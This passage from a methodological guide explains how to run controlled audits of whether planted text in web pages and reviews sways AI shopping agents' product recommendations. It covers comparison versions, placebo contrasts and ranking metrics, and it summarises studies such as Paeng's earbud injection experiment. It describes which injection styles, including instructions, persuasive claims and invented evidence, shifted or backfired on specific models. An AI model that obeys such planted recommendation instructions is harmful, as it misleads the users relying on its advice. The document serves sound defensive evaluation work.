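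A small average gap can hide many changed answers. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total, but the differences split almost evenly between the two groups, 1,382 to 1,421, so the gap was only 0.16 points. Gao and colleagues did not compare two white names with each other, so their data can't show how often switching names within the same group would also have changed the answer.

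These models answered in one word, without tools or searching, so they were not working as agents. The audit shows that the paired design works on models at a large scale, but the evaluator has more to control when an agent chooses what to read.

### What agents add and what they lose

An evaluator can test an agent in ways that would be impossible with an employer. Kline and colleagues had to spread their applications over days and make sure that no two applicants to a company shared a name, email address or phone number. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary résumés, fonts and layouts. An agent without memory starts each new session from the same state and can't tell that it received the same documents a minute ago, so the evaluator can use exact copies.

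Kline and Walters say eight applications is unusually many for one job, and they think hundreds would probably overwhelm the employer. An agent can run the same scenario hundreds of times. Extra versions, or arms, are also easy to add. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, used 135 versions of each decision. An evaluator might test six wordings of a passage in three positions on the page, comparing each combination against the same comparison version.

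An evaluator who repeats runs of one model loses the independent decision-makers of a hiring experiment. Kline and colleagues drew on 11,114 jobs, with many different people deciding whom to call. A thousand runs of one model can establish very precisely how that model responds to a passage in a given scenario, but not how another model would respond. In the hiring audit, results differed even among OpenAI's models. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

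Adding models helps, though 14 models are probably less independent than 14 employers, since they are likely to have learned from much of the same text. More runs can't make up for too few scenarios. If an evaluator tests only earbud recommendations, the results may not hold for hotels or insurance.

Testing one model is enough for some purposes. A company testing whether its own shopping assistant is vulnerable does not need to generalize to other assistants, and a single widely used agent may make far more recommendations than any hiring manager makes decisions.

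### Why each version needs its own session

The potential outcomes that Kline and Walters define depend on the assumption that an employer's response to one application is unaffected by the others in the study. This assumption can fail when the same person receives several of the applications.

Suppose a researcher sends every employer two applications with white names and two with Black names. Each Black-named applicant then competes with two white-named applicants and one Black-named applicant, while each white-named applicant competes with one white-named and two Black-named applicants. The groups therefore differ in their fictitious rivals as well as their names. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, argues that many experiments have confused the effect of the rivals with the effect of the names.

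A strong rival might hurt an applicant by taking the only interview slot, or help by convincing the employer that the whole pool is worth interviewing. In the working-paper version, Phillips (2017) pooled seven existing experiments and found that the helpful effect was larger. When one application was improved, the response rate for the others rose by 31% of the increase for the improved one. In a matched design, this makes discrimination look smaller than it is, because the applicants whom employers disfavour are matched with better-regarded rivals. The 2019 version estimates that correcting for this would increase measured discrimination by 30% on average, under assumptions that Phillips considers reasonable.

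Kline and Walters looked for such spillovers and did not find them. In an experiment with 9,220 applications, the racial mix of the other applications to a job had no significant effect on callbacks. In a Mexican experiment that sent eight applications to each job, their order of arrival made no detectable difference. Spillovers may therefore be small in some hiring studies and substantial in others.

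The problem is far more direct with an agent, because if an evaluator runs both versions in one session, everything from the first run is still in the context during the second. If the injected version comes first, the comparison run also contains the injected passage. If the comparison version comes first, the agent may repeat the list it has already produced.

Suppose again that a passage raises a brand's chances from 30% to 50%, and that in a shared session the agent repeats its first answer half of the time. If each version goes first equally often, the brand will appear in 45% of the injected runs and 35% of the comparison runs, so the evaluator will measure an effect of 10 points when the true effect is 20. A shared session could also exaggerate the effect, for instance if the agent detected what had changed between the two versions and treated that change as the point of the exercise.

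Phillips recommends sending each employer a single application or assigning the names independently. Either remedy gives up some of the precision that comes from matching. An evaluator of an agent can keep that precision, because two fresh sessions can start from the same scenario without affecting each other.

### A basic protocol

An evaluator can put these lessons into practice in seven steps:

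1. Write down the outcomes and the planned analysis before the first run.
2. Save every page, search result and tool response that the agent might need, and use the saved copies for both versions.
3. Build both versions from one master copy, and have a program confirm that they differ only in the passage under test.
4. Start each run in a new session, and restore the agent's memory, files and accounts to the same state.
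5. Let chance decide the order of the runs, and interleave the two versions throughout the test.
6. Keep every run in the analysis, including refusals, crashes and unusable answers.
7. Hide the version from whoever codes the answers, whether that is a person or another model.

The first step matters because an evaluator could measure many features of a recommendation, such as how often a brand appears, where it ranks, how many words it gets and which drawbacks the agent mentions. If a passage had no effect and the evaluator tested 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids most of this risk.

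Saved content keeps changes in the outside world from looking like effects of the passage. Without it, a price cut on Wednesday could produce a difference between injected runs on Monday and comparison runs on Friday. The evaluator needs a saved collection that the agent can search freely, rather than a fixed script, because the passage may change what the agent looks for. A passage about battery life may lead it to search for battery tests, and whatever it finds there is part of the passage's effect.

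Comparing the two versions with a program is especially important when a language model has helped to write them. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used models to generate 100 base candidates and nine variants that signalled traits such as age or disability. They warn that a model asked to add such a signal may also change how qualified the candidate seems. To reduce this risk, they generated neutral résumés first and added the signals in a separate stage. Logging the text that reached the model is also worthwhile, because software can remove a passage before the model receives it, as happened to 91% of the planted texts in one security benchmark.

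Interleaving runs from the two conditions protects the comparison against changes in the agent itself. If a provider updates the model halfway through a test without announcing it, the update will affect both conditions about equally. The early written tests similarly spread letter styles across the groups.

Gao and colleagues excluded any answer that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Excluding failed runs in this way does little harm if failures are rare and equally common in both versions. But a planted passage may itself cause an agent to refuse or stop early. Excluding those runs would then discard part of the effect and make the remaining runs in the two versions no longer comparable.

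The last step addresses the old problem of bias from expectations. An agent audit has no testers who might act on what they expect, although the agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The people who code the answers can still be biased. A coder who knows that a passage praised the sound quality may judge the answer more favorable about sound than it is. Removing version labels and shuffling the answers helps, but an agent sometimes quotes the planted text or remarks on it, which reveals the version. The evaluator can check for this by asking coders to guess each answer's version and seeing whether they do better than chance.

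## What to compare the injected version with

An evaluator can produce a version of a page "without the injection" in several ways, and the measured effect depends on the choice. In Paeng's earbud study, Claude Opus 4.6 put the target brand in its top two in 8% of runs when one review of the brand contained planted text. The rate was 54% with the original review and 28% when Paeng replaced it with a review of another brand. The measured effect of the injection is therefore a drop of 46 percentage points compared with leaving the review untouched, or 20 points compared with the brand having one review fewer, and both figures are correct.

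### Six comparison versions

| Comparison version | What the difference from the injected version measures | What else could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Passage deleted | Total effect of adding the passage | Extra length, shifted positions, extra mentions of the brand |
| Whole document deleted | Effect of having the altered page instead of no page | Lost evidence, another document in the free place |
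| Neutral text of equal length | Effect of what the passage says | Topic and brand mentions, if the neutral text does not match them |
| Same claims, no instruction | What the instruction adds to the claims | A small change in length |
| Same passage naming a rival | Effect of which brand the passage names | The rival's own gain, and what the model already knows about each brand |
| Same words, shuffled | Effect of word order | Meaning that survives the shuffling |

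The natural way to measure how much harm a planted passage did is to compare the injected page with the same page without the passage. This comparison doesn't explain the harm, because adding the passage also makes the page longer, pushes later text further down and repeats the brand's name. Any of these changes might affect the ranking even if the passage said nothing persuasive.

Deleting the whole document makes sense for a developer considering a filter that blocks suspicious pages, because the agent would then have to work without the page. But deletion also removes the page's honest evidence. Opus recommended the brand about half as often after losing one genuine review, even when there was no injection. In a live search, the next result also moves up to fill the gap. If that result praises a rival, the evaluator has removed evidence for one brand and added evidence for another.

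### Neutral text, repetition and shuffled words

Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length keeps the page's layout and removes the message, but really neutral text is hard to find. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one fact in a long text and asked small open models to retrieve it. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When statements in the same format as the fact filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different value for the same item.

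Liu tested a synthetic task on small models, so the figures may not carry over to shopping agents. They do suggest that an evaluator should worry more about the content of a few extra sentences than about the added length. For example, a filler passage about the battery life of other earbuds could change the ranking even if its length matched the injection's.

Leaving the space blank can hurt a model's performance more than filling it with neutral text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 36.0% with blank space of the same length. Hiding the filler from the model while keeping its place in the sequence also did more harm than leaving it visible. Liu recommends visible neutral text in the same positions.

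Shuffling the words of the passage preserves its length and vocabulary exactly, but a scrambled passage that still contains a brand name and several words of praise may still promote the brand. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, a 2024 study, tested language models on questions that depended on given facts and found that shuffling every word in those facts barely affected performance.

The neutral passage should also name the brand as often as the injected one does, because repetition can help or hurt depending on the model. In simulations of social media, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave repeated statements truth ratings about one point higher. GPT-5-nano rated them less interesting but no truer. The neutral passage can repeat the brand name without adding evidence by restating dull facts already on the page, such as what comes in the box.

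### Removing the instruction or changing the name

Many planted passages combine claims about a product with an instruction to recommend it. An evaluator can see what the instruction adds by comparing the injected version with one that keeps the claims but removes the instruction. The claims can still influence the agent, as the attacks disguised as facts in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues showed. To make this version, the evaluator has to decide which sentences are meant to settle the ranking and which describe the product. Deleting every command is not a reliable way to do this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a passage can set an objective without using an imperative, and can use an imperative to change how the agent interprets a figure.

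*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) used several comparison versions to separate the effect of a claim from that of the persuasion around it. Language models reviewed 130 refund, insurance and similar requests that written rules required them to deny, each because one piece of evidence was missing. The baseline was a neutral customer note of similar length. Notes that argued from the existing facts, appealed to emotion or insulted the reviewer raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. A note with one made-up fact that filled the gap raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points in models with reasoning switched off. A comparison with no note could not have shown whether the made-up fact or the longer message caused the increase.

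Changing only the brand that the passage names keeps almost everything else the same, including any general reaction to finding an instruction in a web page. Comparing the two versions is a good test of whether the named brand matters but a poor measure of how much that brand gained. Suppose A's inclusion rate, the share of runs in which it makes the top two, is 30% with no passage and 50% with a passage naming A. The same passage naming brand B lowers A's rate to 24% because B takes some of A's places. A's rates in the two versions differ by 26 points, although the passage naming A raised its rate by only 20.

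Brand names also affect how models rank products. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, replaced every brand name, product name and web address in product pages with a placeholder, so they could change the names and keep every other word the same. Four models ranked the same page 0.44 places higher out of five under its real brand than under an invented one. Even with all the names replaced, the models guessed the original brand from the rest of the text in 38% of cases. An evaluator who swaps in a rival should therefore use a real brand, and should compare that brand's recommendation rate with its own rate before the swap.

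### Position and counterbalancing

An agent may favor a document because of its place in the list. How much this matters depends on the task. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found marked position effects in shopping agents' choices, while *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that reordering retrieved passages hardly changed how often a model answered questions correctly.

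Within a matched pair, the evaluator should use the same document order for both runs, so that order can't explain a difference between them. Across pairs, the evaluator should counterbalance the order, which means varying it so that every document appears in every position equally often. An audit in which the altered page always came first would measure only the effect of an injection at the top of the list.

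With five pages, an evaluator can start from the order ABCDE and repeatedly move the first page to the end. This gives five orders in which each page appears once in each position. B comes right after A in four of them, so it is worth running all five orders backwards as well. Monaco and colleagues used ten balanced orders of five pages and ran each one twice.

Paeng instead shuffled 40 documents at random for each run. This is fair on average, but in 50 runs the altered review would be among the first four documents only about five times, which is too few to tell whether an injection works better near the top.

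The neutral passage should also appear in the same place on the page as the injection, and the software should present both the same way. Yao and colleagues took one made-up claim and either merged it into the customer's request or sent it as a separate message after a reply that said only "Noted." In six of seven settings, the models approved the request more often when the claim was in a separate message, by up to 43 points. The gap appeared again in four settings in a replication. The two versions also labeled the claim differently, which may explain part of the gap, but it remained in three settings when the labels were identical. A neutral passage in a page's main text is therefore a poor comparison for an injection in its metadata.

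When an agent runs its own searches, the evaluator can counterbalance the search results but not the order in which the agent opens them. That order may be part of the injected passage's effect.

### The Injection Paradox study

Paeng collected the 40 documents, mostly Korean blog reviews, in February 2026. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a competitive product from a little-known brand. Four of the documents, including the altered one, were about it. Without the documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended it in 100 runs each, so any recommendation of it depended on what the models read.

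In the "instruction only" version, Paeng added explicit instructions to recommend the product, which made the review about 10% longer. The "persuasion only" version had no such instructions but retold the review with an emotional story, claims that it was up to date and an unsupported number-one ranking. The "all triggers" version combined the two, added a sensational opening and tripled the review's length. The table shows how often each model put the target product in its top two.

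| Model | Runs per version | Original | Persuasion only | Instruction only | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The paradox in the title is that the rate fell with Sonnet and Opus. Three GPT-5 models moved in the attacker's favour, as GPT-4o-mini did. When the directives were in a longer review, the GPT-5 models' rates rose from 24–44% to 82–100%.

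Opus and Sonnet might have ignored the altered review and relied on the other three. To check this, Paeng replaced that review with one of Sennheiser earbuds. The target's rate was then 28% with Opus and 8% with Sonnet. Paeng compared these figures with the all-triggers version and concluded that an injected review is worse for a brand than no review.

That comparison changes more than the instruction, because the all-triggers review was also longer and written differently. The instruction-only version is a cleaner test. Opus's rate was 8% with the instruction and 28% with the review gone, and Fisher's exact test, which Paeng used throughout, gives a p-value of about 0.02. So the conclusion holds for Opus, though the evidence is weaker. For Sonnet, both rates are 8%, so its whole drop from 26% is what one would expect if it had simply ignored the altered review. Even with the all-triggers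 version, Sonnet made one recommendation in 50 runs, against four with the review gone, a difference that could easily be chance.

Opus therefore seems to have discounted the brand's three untouched documents as well. Paeng suggests that it lowered its trust in the whole brand, but acknowledges that a cruder reaction to the brand's name would produce the same result. General distrust of all the documents is less likely, because when Paeng put an injection in an Apple document instead, the Edifier rate with Opus was 46%, not significantly below 54%. But with 50 runs per version, that result is also compatible with a true fall of more than 20 points.

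The length control replaced the altered review with two other Edifier reviews joined together, about three times as long as the original. The brand's rate rose to 66% with Opus and 40% with Sonnet, but neither rise was significant. Extra length alone probably did not cause the suppression. However, the added text also gave evidence for the brand, which could have hidden a harmful effect of length, and Paeng does not present the control as a pure test of length. A neutral passage one tenth as long as the review would have been closer to the injection.

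Opus and Sonnet never refused to answer, but quietly recommended other brands in place of the target. In a further test, Paeng required the models to state whether each document contained an injection before ranking the products. Opus detected the injection every time and nearly always wrote that it would judge the target product fairly, yet ranked that product in the top two in only 4% of runs.

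Paeng also tried warnings and other instructions in the system prompt, and compared the results with the original 54%. But an added instruction can also change the ranking of clean documents. When Opus reasoned step by step over documents with no injection, it recommended the target in 72% of runs. Each defence therefore needs a clean comparison version with the same defence switched on.

The replication with other brands used only the all-triggers version. With Opus, Apple's rate fell from 76% to 42% and Samsung's from 34% to 20%, though Samsung's fall was not significant. Sonnet showed no significant change for either brand, and Haiku recommended both more often. For all three brands, Haiku was the most favourable to the injected brand and Opus the least. Suppression was well established only for Edifier and, with Opus, for Apple.

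These results all come from one product category and one short request in Korean. There was no live retrieval, so a search engine could not demote the altered page and an agent could not decide against opening it. Paeng collected the data over four months and reused the original rates in several later comparisons, so unannounced model updates could have affected the results. The random seeds gave each run the same document order as its counterpart in the other versions. Fisher's exact test treats these matched runs as independent, whereas a paired test could have used the matching.

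### Effects in either direction, and on rivals

Opus's recommendations changed by 46 points, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini's 23, but a one-sided test for promotion would have classed Opus as resistant to the injection. The test should be two-sided unless an evaluator has a strong reason to rule out one direction in advance.

The effect can also depend on how strong the injected claims are. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) paired an unknown skincare brand with a famous one, gave both the same specifications, and then added invented clinical evidence to the unknown brand's description. Claude chose the unknown brand in 13.8% of trials when the claims were subtle, 55.0% when they were moderate and 8.8% when they were aggressive. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose with each level, reaching 92.5% when the claims were aggressive. An evaluator who tested only the aggressive wording would have badly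 underestimated Claude's susceptibility.

A two-sided test needs a baseline rate that can move substantially in both directions. Without the injection, Haiku recommended Edifier in 14% of runs, so its rate could fall by at most 14 points, far less than the 46-point drop seen in Opus. Its baseline rate for Apple was 90%, which could rise by at most 10 points. Monaco and colleagues avoided this problem by first ranking the five unaltered pages, then choosing the page with an average rank closest to third as their target.

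The evaluator should record every option's result, not only the target's, because a top-two list has a fixed number of places. When Opus dropped Edifier entirely in the all-triggers runs, AirPods, Galaxy Buds and Sony earbuds filled 87 of the 100 places. Galaxy Buds gained the most compared with the version without the Edifier review, at nine places, though this could be due to chance.

Rivals also matter because, as Paeng notes, one could exploit the suppression by planting promotional instructions in a brand's own documents. An audit that tracked only that brand would record a failed attempt at promotion, even though the rival had achieved its aim.

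The content of rival pages also affects the size of the shift. In another experiment by Chu and Hou, models always recommended the one well-known brand among ten products with neutral descriptions. The well-known brand's share fell to 19.8% when one unknown brand added claims of authority, but was 93.8% when all nine unknown brands did so. An evaluator should therefore report whether the rival pages contain promotional text.

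### Placebo contrasts

A fault in the audit can still produce a false positive in any of these comparisons. A placebo contrast tests for this by comparing two versions that should have the same effect. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) gives an example from research on whether Russian television news influenced voting in Ukraine. Areas with better reception of the news channels voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so anyway. The researchers checked reception of Russian sports channels, which should not change votes, and found no such pattern.

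A placebo contrast is useful if it has no real effect to find but resembles the main comparison closely enough to share its faults. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the contrast shows a significant difference when the audit is sound, and $p_1$ the chance that it does so when the audit has the fault in question. If it shows no difference, the odds that the audit is sound are multiplied by

$$\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

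With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.80$, the odds rise by a factor of 4.75. If there are so few runs that $p_1$ is only 0.10, they rise by a factor of 1.06, so the result is almost worthless. Eggers and colleagues observe that researchers often present a passed test as reassurance even when it had little chance of finding anything.

The easiest placebo contrast in an agent audit compares two sets of runs of the same comparison version. It can reveal mislabelled runs or a calculation that underestimates chance variation. But it can't show how much the ranking changes when someone edits a page, because the pages are identical. To measure that, the evaluator can compare two versions of the page with different neutral passages in the same place. If their results differ by eight points, either one passage is not neutral or the ranking is sensitive to trivial wording, and an eight-point shift in the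 injected version is then weak evidence that the injection had an effect.

A single neutral passage may have peculiarities that nobody foresees. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers chose placebo texts inconsistently and recommended averaging over many. They used a language model to generate 5,000 placebo texts for two experiments on people. An agent evaluator can write a few dozen neutral passages, check that none contains new evidence about a product, and draw one at random for each pair.

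### A minimum set of versions

To claim that an injection shifted an agent's recommendations, an evaluator needs at least three versions of the page: the original, one with a neutral passage and one with the injected passage. The neutral passages should come from a pool that the evaluator has split in half beforehand, so that comparing the halves provides a placebo contrast without another version. Two further versions help to explain the shift. One keeps the injected passage's claims but removes its instruction, and the other replaces the whole page with a fixed page on an unrelated product, so that the page's place does not go to a direct rival.

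| Difference in inclusion rate | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Injected minus original | Total effect of planting the passage |
| Injected minus neutral | Effect of what the passage says |
| Neutral minus original | Effect of extra text and extra brand mentions |
| One half of the neutral pool minus the other | Placebo contrast: effect of arbitrary wording |
| Injected minus claims only | What the instruction adds to the claims |
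| Claims only minus neutral | Effect of the claims |
| Injected minus page replaced | Whether the altered page is better or worse for the brand than no page |
| Original minus page replaced | What the honest page is worth to the brand |

Suppose the brand makes the top two in 30% of runs with the original page, 31% with a neutral passage, 44% with the claims alone and 50% with the full injection. The total effect then divides into three parts:

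$$50 - 30 = (50 - 44) + (44 - 31) + (31 - 30) = 6 + 13 + 1$$

Most of the shift comes from the claims, so a filter that removed only instructions would leave 14 of the 20 points in place.

The instruction adds those six points when the claims are already there. On its own, it might have a larger, smaller or opposite effect. Sonnet recommended Edifier in 70% of runs with persuasive text alone and in 2% with all the triggers together. An evaluator who had tested the persuasive text and assumed that an instruction would strengthen its effect would have got the direction wrong.

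## Measuring choice, ranking, emphasis and omission

A planted passage can change an agent's answers even if a brand's inclusion rate stays at 30%. The agent might move the brand from third place to first, describe it more favorably, or stop mentioning its recall. An evaluator therefore needs to measure choice, ranking, emphasis and omission separately.

| Outcome | What the evaluator wants to know | Measure |
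|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether the agent recommends the option | Inclusion rate |
| Ranking | Which options the agent lists, and in what order | Jaccard distance for membership, Kendall distance for order |
| Emphasis | How prominently and favourably the answer presents the option | Position, share of text, evaluative wording, caveats |
| Omission | What the answer leaves out that the user needed | Checklist of facts |

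### Outcomes that disagree

One change to the input can have different effects on different outputs. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymized résumés and made twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the candidate's career and qualifications the same and changed the name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models, each playing first an ordinary recruiter and then a senior HR expert, estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

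The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The job lists put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The recommendations described women with more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness, and their overall tone was very slightly more positive for women in nine of the ten combinations. A study of tone alone would have found almost no difference and missed the salary gap.

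An evaluator should therefore choose the main outcome based on the harm being studied and report the other outcomes separately, correcting for multiple comparisons. Averaging the outcomes into one score would let changes in opposite directions cancel out. A general quality score can't replace these separate measures, because it can stay high while the advice becomes unsafe.

### Choice, and who loses

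A passage's effect on choice is the difference in inclusion rate between the two versions. The evaluator should fix the length of the list, or count only the first few places, because an agent that lists five options instead of three will include most brands more often.

With a fixed length, one option's gain is another's loss. If every run produces three recommendations, the inclusion rates of all the options add up to 300% in both versions, so the changes $\Delta_j$ in those rates must cancel:

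$$\sum_j \Delta_j = 0$$

When one brand's share of choices rises by 20 percentage points, its rivals' combined share falls by 20. That fall is not further evidence of an effect, but it is useful to know whether it all came from one rival. When there are only two products, the other product always accounts for the whole fall, and the evaluator can't tell whether the passage made one more attractive or the other less so. Asking the agent to rate each product in a separate session would help to distinguish these explanations, but it would also change the task.

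If one option is clearly best, the evaluator can also measure how often the agent still picks it. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes tests that add biasing text to the descriptions of weaker options, then count how often the agent picks the best option and how often it picks an altered one. This measures harm more directly than a change in inclusion rate. But a large gap in quality may also protect the agent, so a passage that fails in these tests could still work when the options are similar in quality.

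Inclusion rates also have a ceiling. If one passage raises a brand's inclusion rate from 60% to 100%, a much stronger passage can't raise it further, so the two look equally strong.

### Price-equivalent auditing

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get past this ceiling by making the favoured product more expensive. They show a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a sentence to one of them, for example a claim that it is a best-seller. They then raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs a fraction $g$ more than its rival, then

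$$\text{price-equivalent} = \text{the smallest } g \text{ for which } S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

They ran 1,152 trials for each sentence, with 24 trials for each combination of six product pairs and eight premiums from 0 to 26%. The product with the added sentence appeared first in half of the trials, and each product in a pair had the sentence equally often. The halfway point usually fell between two tested premiums, so they estimated it by interpolation.

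The full study included 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines. The main subject was GPT-4o, an older model. When prices were equal, it chose the headphones with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in six conditions, but the price-equivalents of those conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The table shows five of those conditions and one with a lower choice rate.

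| What the added sentence conveyed | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Low stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Recommendation by experts | 100% | 19.8% |
| Top best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (rival: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

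A serial number gives no reason to prefer a pair of headphones, but the products were otherwise so alike that almost any addition could break the tie. A choice rate near 100% may therefore show only that the options were evenly matched. The choice rate and the price premium at which the model switches can also rank sentences in opposite orders. The product with the low-stock sentence was chosen more often than the one with the sentence about buyers keeping it, but GPT-4o stopped choosing it at a far smaller premium. In the test of the sentence about buyers keeping the product, the rival also had an added sentence, so part of the effect may come from the mention of returns making the model less likely to choose the rival.

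A price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the strength of the sentence. Buecheler and colleagues tested price sensitivity with pairs of identical products, one priced 10% higher. GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, and Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the rival's price, probably more because of its low price sensitivity than because of the claim. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked whichever product came first in about 97% of trials. Its choice rates were near 50% for most sentences, which could easily be mistaken for resistance to them.

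The exact percentages are also unstable. The price-equivalent of the strongest best-seller claim moved by about eight points across four wordings of the request. For the weaker claim of 10,000 customers, it ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. Buecheler and colleagues trust the rough size and order of the results, but not the exact figures. If a model still prefers the product at the highest premium, the audit gives only a lower bound on the price-equivalent. If a sentence makes the model less likely to choose the product, the evaluator would have to cut the price instead of raising it.

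When an agent recommends two or three brands out of many, a 50% choice rate is not a natural benchmark. Buecheler and colleagues give a more general definition that instead uses the product's choice rate without the added sentence. Suppose a brand's inclusion rate is 30% in the comparison version and 95% in the injected version. The evaluator would raise the brand's price in the injected version until the rate fell back to 30%. If that took a 12% premium, the injected passage would be worth as much to the brand as a 12% price cut, without the brand lowering its price. The evaluator must change the price on every page that quotes it, since contradictory prices could themselves affect the ranking. Each premium tested also needs its own set of runs, so the method is worth using mainly when inclusion rates are close to 100%.

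### Order and membership

Suppose an agent recommends earbuds A, B and C, in that order, in the comparison version. Jaccard distance measures how far another list differs in membership. If $P$ and $Q$ are the sets of options on the two lists, it is

$$d_J = 1 - \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

If the injected version gives D, A, B, the lists share two of the four options that appear on either, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance ranges from 0, when the lists have the same members, to 1, when they have none in common.

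Jaccard distance ignores order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that by overlap alone, a top-ten list and its exact reverse would count as very close. Kendall distance measures differences in order by counting the pairs of options that the two lists rank in opposite orders. If the list is A, B, C without the injection and C, A, B with it, two of the three pairs (A and C, B and C) have changed order, so the distance is 2 out of a possible 3.

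The original definition of Kendall distance requires both lists to have the same members. Fagin and colleagues extend it by treating an option missing from a list as ranked below everything on it. The distance between A, B, C and D, A, B is then 3, because D ranks below A, B and C in the first list and above all three in the second.

| Injected list (comparison list: A, B, C) | Kendall distance | Jaccard distance |
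|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0.5 |
| D, A, B | 3 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same Jaccard distance, although D is third in one and first in the other. The extended rule doesn't settle how to count two options that appear together on one list and are both missing from the other, because the other list gives no order for them. Fagin and colleagues let the evaluator count such a pair as 0, or as ½ to stay neutral. The plan should specify which value to use, because the choice affects every comparison in which at least two options drop out.

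The evaluator also needs a rule for runs in which the agent recommends nothing. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) compares the exercises a model suggests to a learner with those the learner is ready for, and counts two empty sets as identical. That works for comparing which items are in each set, but the evaluator should report refusals separately so that two refusals don't look like ordinary agreement.

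Neither distance can be negative, and two runs of the same version often produce different lists, so the average distance between injected and comparison runs is positive even when a passage has no effect. Keita and colleagues met this problem when comparing GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé. When the model played the ordinary recruiter, the lists had an average Jaccard similarity (one minus the distance) of only 0.37, which looks like a large effect of gender. But in a small separate test on eight résumés, the similarity was 0.517 between two answers to the same prompt and 0.527 between answers for men and women. Changing the gender had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation in that test.

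An evaluator should subtract the distance between repeated runs of one version from the distance between versions. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses this kind of baseline to measure how a description of the user changes the brands that a chatbot recommends. For the baseline, it splits ten runs with the same description into two groups of five and compares the sets of brands that appear in each group. For the effect, it compares the sets from all ten runs with each description. Sets pooled from ten runs tend to be more stable than sets pooled from five, so this method probably understates the effect of the description. An evaluator should pool the same number of runs for every set.

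The distances show that a list changed but not which options the change favoured, so the evaluator also needs each option's inclusion rate and average rank.

### Emphasis and echoed words

Two answers can recommend the same earbuds in the same order and still leave the reader with different impressions. Four things are fairly easy to record for each option:

- its position;
- its share of the text;
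- the words of praise and criticism that the answer applies to it;
- the caveats attached to it, such as a drawback or a condition.

Keita and colleagues score a job's position as the reciprocal of its rank, so first place scores 1, fifth place scores 0.2 and a job missing from the list scores 0. An advantage of this measure is that every run gets a score, even when the job doesn't appear.

Shares of text have the same built-in trade-off as inclusion rates. Suppose an answer gives four products 50 words each, and the injected version gives the target 100 words and leaves the other three descriptions unchanged. The target's share rises from 25% to 40%, while each rival's falls from 25% to 20%. An evaluator who also records word counts won't wrongly report that the injected passage shortened the rivals' descriptions.

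General tone scores can miss changes in wording. Keita and colleagues scored recommendations for men and women on a scale from −1 to +1, and the score never differed by more than 0.009 between the two groups. They found a difference only when they counted kinds of adjective. An evaluator should likewise count words related to the planted passage's theme, such as words about sound quality if the passage praises a product's sound. The evaluator should count caveats separately, because an agent can keep all the praise in an answer and omit the one sentence that would have put the buyer off.

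Wording may also change because the model repeats words from its input. The female résumés contained words like "empathetic", so a recommendation could seem warmer just by reusing them. To check for this, Keita and colleagues took every adjective that appeared in only one of a pair's two résumés and removed it from both recommendations. For the ordinary recruiter, the gap in warm adjectives shrank from between 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 0 and 1.3 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 2.28 points to 0.06, while about 70% of the DeepSeek model's gap remained.

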